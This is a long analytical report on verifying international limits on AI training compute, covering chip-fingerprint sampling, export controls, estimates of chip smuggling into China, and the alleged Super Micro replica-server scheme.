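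The conversion depends on the type of arithmetic and on how close chips run to full speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents by the speed of a chip's 8-bit arithmetic, which major developers now widely use for training, whereas Shavit's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so an 8-bit run needs half as many chips and inspectors need twice as many samples. But Shavit also assumes that chips always run at full speed. A run that reaches only half that speed needs twice as many chips, which cancels the effect of switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

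H100-equivalents also measure computing speed rather than the number of physical chips. A newer Nvidia B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a training run on B200s uses only 40% as many chips as the same run on H100s. If every chip is equally likely to be selected, inspectors are less likely to sample one from the B200 run. They can correct for this by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed.

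### Runs just over the limit, and runs shared between owners

Suppose the rules forbid training runs above H operations. A fingerprint from the first H operations doesn't show a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Inspectors need a later fingerprint, so Shavit promises a 90% detection probability only for runs of at least 2H. With the same sample, inspectors would catch a run that stops at 1.5H 68% of the time, and one that stops at 1.1H only 21% of the time.

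Shavit responds that the rule can set its limit at half the size that matters. Halving H doubles the required sample, which inspectors could probably manage for frontier runs. He adds that a model's performance improves slowly with extra computation, so a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may not matter much. That argument seems reasonable for a general limit on size, but less so if the limit marks a level at which governments expect a dangerous capability.

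The timing is a more serious problem, because the equation gives a 90% chance of catching the run within T_m days of its end, when the model already exists. By then the owner could have copied the weights without leaving a trace, and Shavit notes that people could use the copies on consumer hardware. To intervene before a run reaches the limit, inspectors have to look for smaller runs and sample continuously, and the number of samples rises in proportion.

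Several owners could also lend chips to a shared run. Suppose ten owners have 100,000 chips each, and each contributes a tenth of the 314 chips that a 10^25 run needs. If inspectors examine 771 chips at one owner, they have a 21% chance of finding evidence. If they examine 771 at each of the ten, the chance is back to 90%, because they are in effect taking 7,710 samples from a single pool of a million chips. Pooling therefore defeats an inspection of one suspect, but not sampling at the same rate everywhere. Shavit recommends this uniform sampling for international use, and the worldwide figures above are based on it.

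A uniform rate only works if all the owners are subject to inspection. If half the chips in a shared run are in a country outside the agreement, the detection probability drops to 68%. An exemption for small sites would create a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places could jointly carry out a large run, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. By Shavit's equation, a 5 × 10^26 run needs about 15,900 H100s for a year. Four sites of 5,000 would be enough if the distance between them slowed the run by less than a fifth.

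Shavit's register lists the owner of each chip, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. A cloud company asked about a fingerprint would have to get the training record from its customer, possibly long after the customer has left.

### Chips that the sample cannot reach

Shavit wants to start the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. An international consortium would count these plants' output and track each wafer as other firms cut it up and packaged the chips. If anything went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The random inspections would also test the register, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

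This has to be very accurate, because the 15,900 H100s for a 5 × 10^26 run are 0.08% of a stock of 20 million. Sales figures can't reveal a gap that small. Epoch AI says that most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its totals leave out the output of smaller makers and don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

Smuggling shows how large the gap could be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that smugglers have brought about 452,000 H100-equivalents into China, with a 90% range from 193,500 to 1,345,000. At full speed, 452,000 H100s would complete a 5 × 10^26 run in under two weeks. This is a theoretical maximum. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and according to ChinaTalk they may be hard to use in large clusters without Nvidia's technical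 support. But a violator who could take a year would need only about 3.5% of them. If China joined a treaty, some of these chips might end up on the register, though their owners would have obvious reasons not to declare them.

Chips without the firmware create another gap. When Shavit wrote, owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the security features that his fingerprints require. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones outnumbered them, but conceded that they set a lower limit on the size of run that inspectors can reliably detect. That limit has risen with every year that the proposal has not been put into practice. If every new chip from mid-2026 carried the firmware and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would be only about 6% of the total after three years. But they would still amount to 31 million H100-equivalents,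 minus those that had worn out, and one forbidden run needs only a tiny part of them.

Some chips that could run the firmware would have to be exempt. Scientists use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to tell whether a chip is training a model. He also wants to spare universities and small research groups the cost. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners had agreed to have monitored. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, exempting 0.1% would leave out 20,000, again enough for a 5 × 10^26 run. An exemption policy would need to limit how many exempt chips can sit in one place or work together, and Shavit leaves open how inspectors would later verify the way chips had been connected.

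### When an examination misses

Equation 1 has no term for sensitivity, so it assumes that an inspector who examines a fingerprinted chip from the forbidden run always recognises the violation. As in the general formula, sensitivity q multiplies the chance that a draw produces evidence, so halving q roughly doubles the required sample size. These figures are again new calculations, for a stock of 20 million chips.

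| Sensitivity | Samples a year, 10^25 run | Samples a year, 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153,000 | 3,060 |
| 0.5 | 306,000 | 6,110 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 million | 30,600 |
| 0.01 | 15 million | 306,000 |

Even if inspectors recognised only one violation in ten, about 31 of them could still do the work in the frontier case at Shavit's rate. With the same recognition rate, a 10^25 run would require about 1,500 inspectors, more than five times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.

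The value of q would depend on how the owner cheats. An owner can disable the fingerprints and hope that inspectors don't notice the tampering, or leave them alone and forge a training record that makes the run look legal. A sensible cheat would pick whichever is less likely to be caught, so q can't be higher than the sensitivity of the weaker check, however good the other check is. As with any alteration that works the same way on every chip, a forgery method that always succeeded would make q zero, and inspectors would miss the run no matter how many chips they sampled.

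### Matching a record to a fingerprint

To check a record, inspectors have to establish that the training it describes would have produced the weights behind the fingerprint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit starts from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. The checker picks a few pairs of neighbouring saved copies of the model, repeats only the training between them, and compares each result with the later copy. For the stretch that contains the fingerprint, part of the result should also match the weights that the chip saved. Owners would not want to hand over their data and models, so the checks would run on computers that both sides trust.

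Inspectors have to allow some tolerance in the match, because small hardware differences make two repetitions of the same training diverge. Too much tolerance makes forgery easier, but too little makes honest owners fail. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 150 investigations a year from 153,000 samples.

By 2023, other researchers had found ways to fool the original method, proof of learning, and Shavit thinks his version is even harder to secure. In proof of learning, the forger is an outsider who has the finished model and the training data but doesn't know the order in which the developer used the data. In Shavit's version, the forger is the chip owner, who knows exactly how the real run went and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. Shavit defines a solution as a method that accepts nearly all true records, takes inspectors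 a limited amount of computing time, and makes every successful forgery cost more than some high minimum, but he doesn't have one that provably does this.

He does suggest ways to make forgery harder. Owners could be required to start every run from random weights produced by a known formula, so that they can't present one long run as a series of short ones. They could also be required to register a hash of their data and settings before training starts, so that a forger would have to commit to a false record before knowing which weights the chips will save. Registering data in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data doesn't exist when the run begins. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, which may deter owners from forging a record even if no single test is reliable.

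### What later proposals changed

Later work has kept the fingerprints but relies on them less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes logging on the chip one of six layers of verification, each meant to detect violations largely on its own. It also proposes devices outside the chip that record network traffic or power use. Some of these could work with chips that governments don't trust, which would help with the millions that owners already have. Scher and Thiergart discuss a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and can save snapshots of its memory. This keeps Shavit's idea but moves the task off the chip's own firmware.

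The argument from sampling has changed more. Shavit asks whether inspectors would sample at least one chip used in a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre registers everything its chips do, inspectors verify part of that record, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. This doesn't depend on finding a chip used in the forbidden run, but unlike sampling for fingerprints, it needs a good estimate of how much work the chips could have done. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error leaves 1,000 chips' worth of work unexplained, three times the number of chips needed to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a year.

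Forged records remain a problem for both approaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among its open research problems how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial repetition of the training. Another is how to find where a program keeps its model in memory when the owner may be trying to disguise the location. The fingerprinting firmware needs to find it to copy the right data. Until researchers make substantial progress on such problems, owners will probably be able to get around the technical layers, whether on the chip or outside it, according to the paper.

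## Border screening and end-use checks on exported AI chips

Shavit's inspectors are hypothetical, but officials already look for AI chips that have ended up with the wrong owner. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. Its officers use licence applications, shipping records and the power to hold cargo, but have no fingerprints to read and no register of the world's chips. They also visit buyers in end-use checks, to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that exported goods are where they should be.

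Suppose a company in Malaysia orders a few hundred AI servers from a US manufacturer and secretly plans to send them on to China. Officials could discover the plan when the exporter applies for a licence, when it files customs paperwork, when the crates pass through a port, or after the servers arrive.

### Licences, paperwork and scanners

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and adds a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt but must report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia has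 also required its own permits since July 2025, even for US chips that only pass through the country (The Decoder, *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*).

The November rule also covers chips that never enter China. A supplier anywhere needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. If the data centre's operator won't identify its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

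Licence review happens mostly on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In the fiscal year that ended that September, officials made only 54 visits to buyers before shipment, about one for every 565 applications. A front company with tidy documents could probably get through such a review. But the licence would at least record the servers' intended recipient, and officials could use that record as a declared inventory for later visits.

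An export declaration describes the goods and names the recipient. BIS specialists search these declarations for suspicious shipments, so an exporter who describes AI servers as ordinary computer parts may keep them from turning up in the search. Prosecutors do pursue false declarations. One conviction in the annual report involved false export filings that helped a ring smuggle stolen vehicles.

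An X-ray scanner at the port shows the shape and density of a crate's contents. It might reveal servers in a crate that should contain furniture, but it can't show whether the servers' chips are restricted, because chips of the same size and packaging can differ in memory, connection speed, or which circuits the maker has disabled. When BIS made some chip sales to China possible in January 2026, it required an independent party in the US to test the chips' performance before export.

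Reading the model number off every chip wouldn't be enough to determine whether a shipment is legal either. The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The same chip may therefore be legal to export to one buyer but not to another.

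BIS reports 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. It doesn't report how many shipments officers scanned or opened to find them, so these figures don't show what share of cargo is screened or how likely screening is to detect illegal goods.

### Visits after delivery

Once the servers are in Malaysia, an official may inspect them. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, including 1,786 after shipment. Its own officers, stationed at embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, and the annual report doesn't break them down by country or result.

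The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them (80%) favourable, meaning the buyer was using the goods as the rules required. It rated 38 (6%) unfavourable because officers saw signs of a violation. The other 94 (14%) were "unverified", usually because the officer couldn't find the company, enter the building or determine where the goods had gone.

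These percentages don't measure how common violations are. BIS chose the shipments because they looked risky, which should raise the share of bad results. But well-prepared violators lower it, since an operator who shows the officer dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, may well get a favourable rating. The unverified results are also hard to interpret, because a company that has vanished may be a smuggler's front or may have gone out of business.

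Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security selected 642 of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The highest yearly share was 0.0125%, in 2023. The audit's summary puts the share at "less than 1 percent" a year, which is true but makes the programme sound much larger than it is.

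The total includes all exports, most of which are presumably goods that nobody would want to inspect. Coverage of sensitive technology must be higher, but the audit has no separate figure for AI chips. It also provides little information about the servers in the example, which would count as exports to Malaysia because their paperwork lists that destination. Only a visit there could show that they were missing.

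### What happens after a bad result

BIS staff are supposed to open an investigative lead after every unfavourable check, but in the Russia and Belarus audit they had not done so for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. After an unverified check, they are supposed to add the parties to an internal watch list within days, so that future licence applications get more scrutiny. Of the 94 parties to unverified checks, 15 were not on the list and 23 were added more than a year after the check closed. In one case, an officer reported that a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and had not answered requests for a visit. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, a public list of companies that BIS couldn't verify, but nobody nominated it.

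The China audit found that 99 of the 642 checks had stayed open for months or years. Officials never carried out 23 of those 99. Among the other 76, staff failed to open five investigative leads and didn't add the parties from 13 checks to the watch list. Managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case-management system can't send reminders.

BIS accepted the China audit's recommendations but disputed its conclusion that enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are the main way BIS verifies that nobody has diverted exported goods. Both points seem fair. Criminal investigators and journalists exposed most of the large, publicly known chip-smuggling cases, but they do not routinely check whether a particular server is still in its rack.

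### How a few visits can still find a smuggler

If BIS chose its visits at random, they would rarely catch a smuggler. In fiscal year 2024, it selected 174 of 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for visits. Under random selection, a smuggler with 100 of those shipments would have had about a 1% chance of having any of them checked.

Suppose that specialists can identify the riskiest 1% of exports and make all their visits there, and that all 100 of the smuggler's shipments are in that group. Visits still cover only 0.01% of all exports, but each of the smuggler's shipments is 100 times as likely to get one, and the chance that at least one is visited rises to 62%. If officers notice a diversion in only half of the visits to diverted goods, the chance of detection is 39%.

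Because visits go only to the riskiest 1%, a smuggler who looks ordinary enough to stay out of that group has no chance of being visited.

It's unclear how well BIS picks its targets. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that most of the specialists interviewed about Russia and Belarus didn't know the official targeting guidelines or didn't indicate that they used them. One searched transactions up to 12 months old and another went back five years. None did a risk assessment. They looked through millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. Many kept no record of why they chose a shipment. The auditors had reported similar problems in 2020. They also concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

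Missing follow-up does less damage than poor targeting. If 18% of findings led nowhere, the same share as the seven missing leads among 38, the 62% in the example would fall to 55%. Poor targeting could lower it to 1%. The auditors' complaints about watch lists and overdue files are justified, but better targeting would probably find more smugglers than fixing those problems.

Repeat shipments also make a smuggling network easier to detect. Suppose customs officers open 2% of shipments at random and always recognise a smuggled server. Each smuggled shipment has a 98% chance of getting through, but if a network sends 50, officers have a 64% chance of catching at least one. Investigators can then use the network's invoices, bank records and messages to trace its earlier shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes this point about chip smuggling and concludes that detection is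 easier than interception.

The difference matters a great deal for keeping the chips out of China. In this example, about 31 of the 50 shipments would get through on average before officers first caught one or the network finished shipping. Late discovery may still deter other smugglers if the penalty is large enough, but it rarely brings the chips back.

### How many chips got through

Nobody has a count of smuggled AI chips. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of vendors in China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors advertise for customers, by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

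Epoch AI reuses this method for half of its estimate. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor, which it estimates are about 18% of the total.

The evidence on vendors is thin. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 but spoke to only 25. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Some vendors may have advertised chips they didn't have. If vendors buy from each other, adding up their sales counts the same chip more than once.

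The other half of Epoch's estimate starts from the point where chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch used indictments and press investigations to count about 282,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had allegedly diverted, or that were missing, by the end of 2025. Almost 90% of these come from two cases. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000. The second case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips (111,000 H100-equivalents) than Nvidia could find in the company's data centres.

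Epoch discounts these allegations because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumes that 50% to 100% of the Super Micro servers and 0% to 100% of the missing Megaspeed chips got there. Taking the middle of both ranges leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch also assumes that about 80% of what is reported is accurate, which lowers the total to about 150,000. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, for which its median guess is 25%, and gets about 600,000. This rough reconstruction is close to the median of 530,000 in Epoch's simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times.

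The vendor method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch combines the two methods to estimate a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

The table shows medians and 90% ranges from Epoch's comparison with the earlier estimates. The ChinaTalk figures for 2025 build on Grunewald and Fist's for 2024, so the two sets are not independent evidence.

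| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates are closer when counted in chips than in H100-equivalents, because Epoch thinks smugglers moved newer models. For 2025, it assumes about half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200.

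Epoch's combined range is narrower than either method's range because Epoch averages random draws from the two. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But both rely heavily on the same few press investigations and some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### Why documented cases don't give a detection rate

The 282,000 documented H100-equivalents are 43% of the estimated total of 660,000, but that figure can't be used as the share of smuggling that the authorities detect, because Epoch got much of the total by assuming a detection rate. With the same 150,000 discounted H100-equivalents, a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million smuggled chips and a rate of 80% implies only about 190,000. Epoch says it can't tell from the evidence which of such different rates is right. (Its main text gives 10–80% as the likely range, while a footnote has 10–60%.)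 Its median detection rate of 25% comes largely from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The number of documented cases is also the wrong numerator for a detection rate, because it includes unproven allegations and leaves out investigations that are still secret. In the Super Micro case, for example, BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public. The database also excludes diversions known to have failed, so it would not count a shipment that customs officers seized at the port, even though screening is meant to produce such seizures.

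A few large cases also dominate the total. Without the Super Micro investigation, the documented amount would be half as large, even though border screening and end-use checks would have been just as effective. The documented share of smuggled chips is a poor guide to a particular smuggler's chance of being caught, and an even worse guide to how often a scan or visit detects smuggling.

### Trade statistics, stock counts and informants

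A smuggler who hides a shipment from the exporting country may have no reason to hide it from the importing one. Epoch AI compared customs records for servers and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

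Such gaps can have innocent causes. Importers often record where goods were made and exporters where they are sending them, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in one country's figures and not the other's. The category also includes unrestricted servers. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, the totals identify only a route, not a company or building. They are probably most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. C4ADS (2026), a research group, used more detailed trade data and six months of government records. It says its count almost certainly understates the number of diverted chips, because it included only chips the documents mention explicitly.

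The Megaspeed figures compare the company's imports with a count of the servers at its sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. A complete count like this doesn't depend on drawing the right sample, but the seller must know what it delivered and have access to every building. The count also can't show where the missing chips went, so Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none reached China.

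The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would pay people inside smuggling operations to tell BIS where the chips went. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants whose original information leads to successful enforcement would get 10–30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not retaliate against staff who made them. In 2025, BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on the software company Cadence Design Systems for illegal exports to China. On a fine of that size, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million.

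Rewarding informants could have a large effect because one informant is enough to expose an operation. If 20 people know about it and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the reward raises each person's chance to 10%, that becomes 88%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but real conspirators don't, and they may recruit relatives or share the profits to keep each other quiet. The reward also depends on fines being collected. It should therefore work best against manufacturers and large cloud companies, and less well against a shell company with no money, unless the shell company's informants can also implicate a richer firm.

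The bill was not yet law as of its last recorded action. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists it as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to the wtfvote.us entry for that version. The bill was not among the three chip bills that Eastland named in December as cleared for the annual defence bill, though Congress could still pass it separately.

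## The dummy servers shown to inspectors in Southeast Asia

Half of the smuggled or missing computing power that Epoch AI documented comes from a single case, in which inspections did take place. In 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that many of these servers went to China while inspectors saw thousands of non-working replicas (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

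Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026: Wally Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Steven Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly told the buyer's executives which servers to order. Super Micro sent the servers through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025. Liaw had urged the buyer to hurry because new export restrictions were due on 13 May, according to the detailed account of the indictment in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026).

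Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), another summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

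### The audit and the government visit

The first audit began in late 2024, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro employee to carry it out. Super Micro planned a more rigorous one for August 2025, to confirm that the servers had reached the buyer's warehouses. Sun allegedly estimated that staging the replicas would take about 100 people, with forklift operators and a shuttle bus from their hotel. Gerut writes that during the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was off site "enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense.

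Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had included 2,107 units in three warehouses. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes the same figure to the compliance team's records. The figure is only a count, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tested a unit.

The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 was an end-use check by a BIS officer. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it. On 18 December, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the two brokers using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

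Prosecutors haven't said publicly whether the officer opened a box, compared serial numbers with a list or switched anything on. They also haven't said how BIS rated the visit. The August auditors apparently didn't notice the replicas, but it's unclear whether the officer in December did.

### How the deception came to light

Prosecutors also have not explained how they discovered the scheme. Their press release and a second version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, credit the FBI and BIS with the investigation. Both cite the camera footage and describe encrypted messages between the defendants, but neither mentions an inspector who recognised a replica.

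Warnings began almost two years before the December 2025 visit. In April 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese universities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers from Super Micro and other manufacturers. In December 2024, after questions from the Commerce Department, Nvidia reportedly asked its large distributors to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System, a pension fund suing Super Micro, recounts both reports in its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). Trade evidence of this kind may have led investigators to suspect the buyer already, and they may have used the visit to test that suspicion. That is a guess, but it fits the speed of the case, since prosecutors filed the indictment only three months after the visit.

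Liaw's trial may settle the question. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His agreement with prosecutors requires him to testify if they ask, and he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. The claims about Liaw, who pleaded not guilty in April, and Chang, who is a fugitive, remain allegations. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which told the AP that the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls.

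Reports differ on some dates. EconoTimes dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, a month after other outlets had reported the plea. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives 2 November as the start of Liaw's trial, but Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, had already reported in June that it would move to March 2027. In December, EconoTimes listed a court date of 3 May 2027 for Liaw without saying whether it was for the trial, so the trial may have been delayed again.

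### Why 2,107 units proved so little

The August sample was large enough that it should have revealed even a rare violation, but most or all of the units shown may have been fake. Epoch AI's figure of 141,000 H100-equivalents for this case corresponds to about 7,000 servers if each held eight B200s, or 17,600 if each held eight H100s. The 2,107 units shown would then be between 12% and 30% of everything the buyer ordered over the two years.

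Inspectors can't confirm by counting that each object in the room is the server that the manufacturer sold. They have to authenticate it, because a good replica will pass a count. Reading serial numbers adds little if somebody has moved the stickers, although labels that tear when peeled would have made this harder. The sensitivity of the check, q, was therefore close to zero, and counting all 2,107 units was hardly better than counting 20.

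The sampling formula can overstate the chance of detection when q, the chance that an auditor recognizes a given replica as fake, is small but not zero. Suppose a badly placed sticker gives a replica away once in a thousand times. If the auditor inspected 2,107 replicas and each inspection were independent, the chance of noticing at least one fake would be 88%. But an auditor who accepts the first replica will probably accept the rest, so the real chance would be much closer to 0.1% than to 88%.

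Fortune (2026) quotes an outside commentator, Rybicki, who calls the scheme "pretty sophisticated". The logistics were elaborate, but the method relied on stickers and imitation servers that only had to be convincing enough to pass a count.

If every unit was a replica, authenticating any one of them would have exposed the scheme. A buyer would naturally respond by keeping some real servers among the replicas. As an indication of the proportions, prosecutors in a separate Taiwanese indictment allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. If replicas had replaced those 74, an inspector who picked three of the 130 at random would have had a 92% chance of picking at least one replica.

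The table applies the same calculation to the 2,107 units in the August audit. It assumes that the check always recognises a replica, and that two technicians can test four servers a day and cost $3,000 a day, including travel. These costs are guesses, but they give a sense of scale.

| Replicas among the 2,107 units | Servers to test for at least a 90% chance | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
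| All | 1 | 1 | $3,000 |
| Half | 4 | 1 | $3,000 |
| 10% | 22 | 6 | $18,000 |
| 1% | 218 | 55 | $165,000 |

Even the most expensive of these inspections would cost less than half as much as one B200 server at the prices in this case. It also wouldn't be needed to catch a smuggler on this scale, who can't send most of the servers to China and still keep 99% of them in the warehouse. The inspector has to choose which units to check, though, because the warehouse staff would bring out a real one.

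### Switching on a server and checking its key

Inspectors can detect a non-working replica by trying to switch it on. The main difficulty is power, because an eight-chip server can draw 10 kilowatts or more at full load and a warehouse may have no suitable supply. Inspectors could bring equipment for a brief start-up or take the selected units to a nearby data centre, provided they stay with them on the way. Opening the server first would take only minutes and might be enough to expose a crude copy.

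Smugglers could respond with better replicas, such as a server case containing a cheap computer that starts up and lists eight B200s that aren't there. Inspectors could make this harder by giving the server a large calculation and timing it, since a cheap computer would be far too slow. But a fast result wouldn't show that the server is one the buyer ordered, because the buyer might have borrowed it from another company.

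Inspectors can use the secret device key inside each chip to check whether the chip was originally installed in that server. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector compares the key with a record of which chips went into which server. The server already has to be running for the other tests, so most of the extra cost comes from keeping that record. Nvidia and Super Micro would have to maintain it from the factory onwards, and the inspectors would need a copy that the buyer's allies inside the manufacturer couldn't edit.

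The inspector also has to cut the server off from every network. Otherwise a replica in Malaysia could pass the random number to the real chip in China and return a valid signature. The check also fails if somebody has extracted the key from the chip. Smugglers can still move a genuine server to China days after it passes, so inspectors would have to return or have a way to check the servers remotely.

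### Arriving sooner

Short notice would have made the August staging much harder. Moving thousands of boxes with a crew of 100 takes time, and an auditor who arrived a few days early might have found a nearly empty warehouse. By December the replicas already existed, but Sun and his colleague were allegedly still working on the stickers the day before the visit, so an officer who came a day early might have caught them doing it.

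The main direct drawback of short notice is wasted trips, when nobody is there to open the door or the servers have moved for a legitimate reason. Access is a harder problem, since the audit of BIS's Russia-related checks found that its officers can't always get into a building. A buyer may also cooperate only if given some notice. Short notice doesn't make a count any better at telling replicas from real servers, so a buyer who keeps finished replicas in the warehouse all year can pass an unannounced count as easily as an announced one.

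### Who employs the auditor

Super Micro was auditing a customer it profited from. In fiscal year 2024, that customer was its 11th largest, with $99.7 million in sales. The auditors worked for Super Micro, and the people allegedly running the scheme included a Super Micro board member and the head of one of its overseas offices. According to the indictment, one auditor was friendly from the start and another accepted the buyer's hospitality instead of watching the audit.

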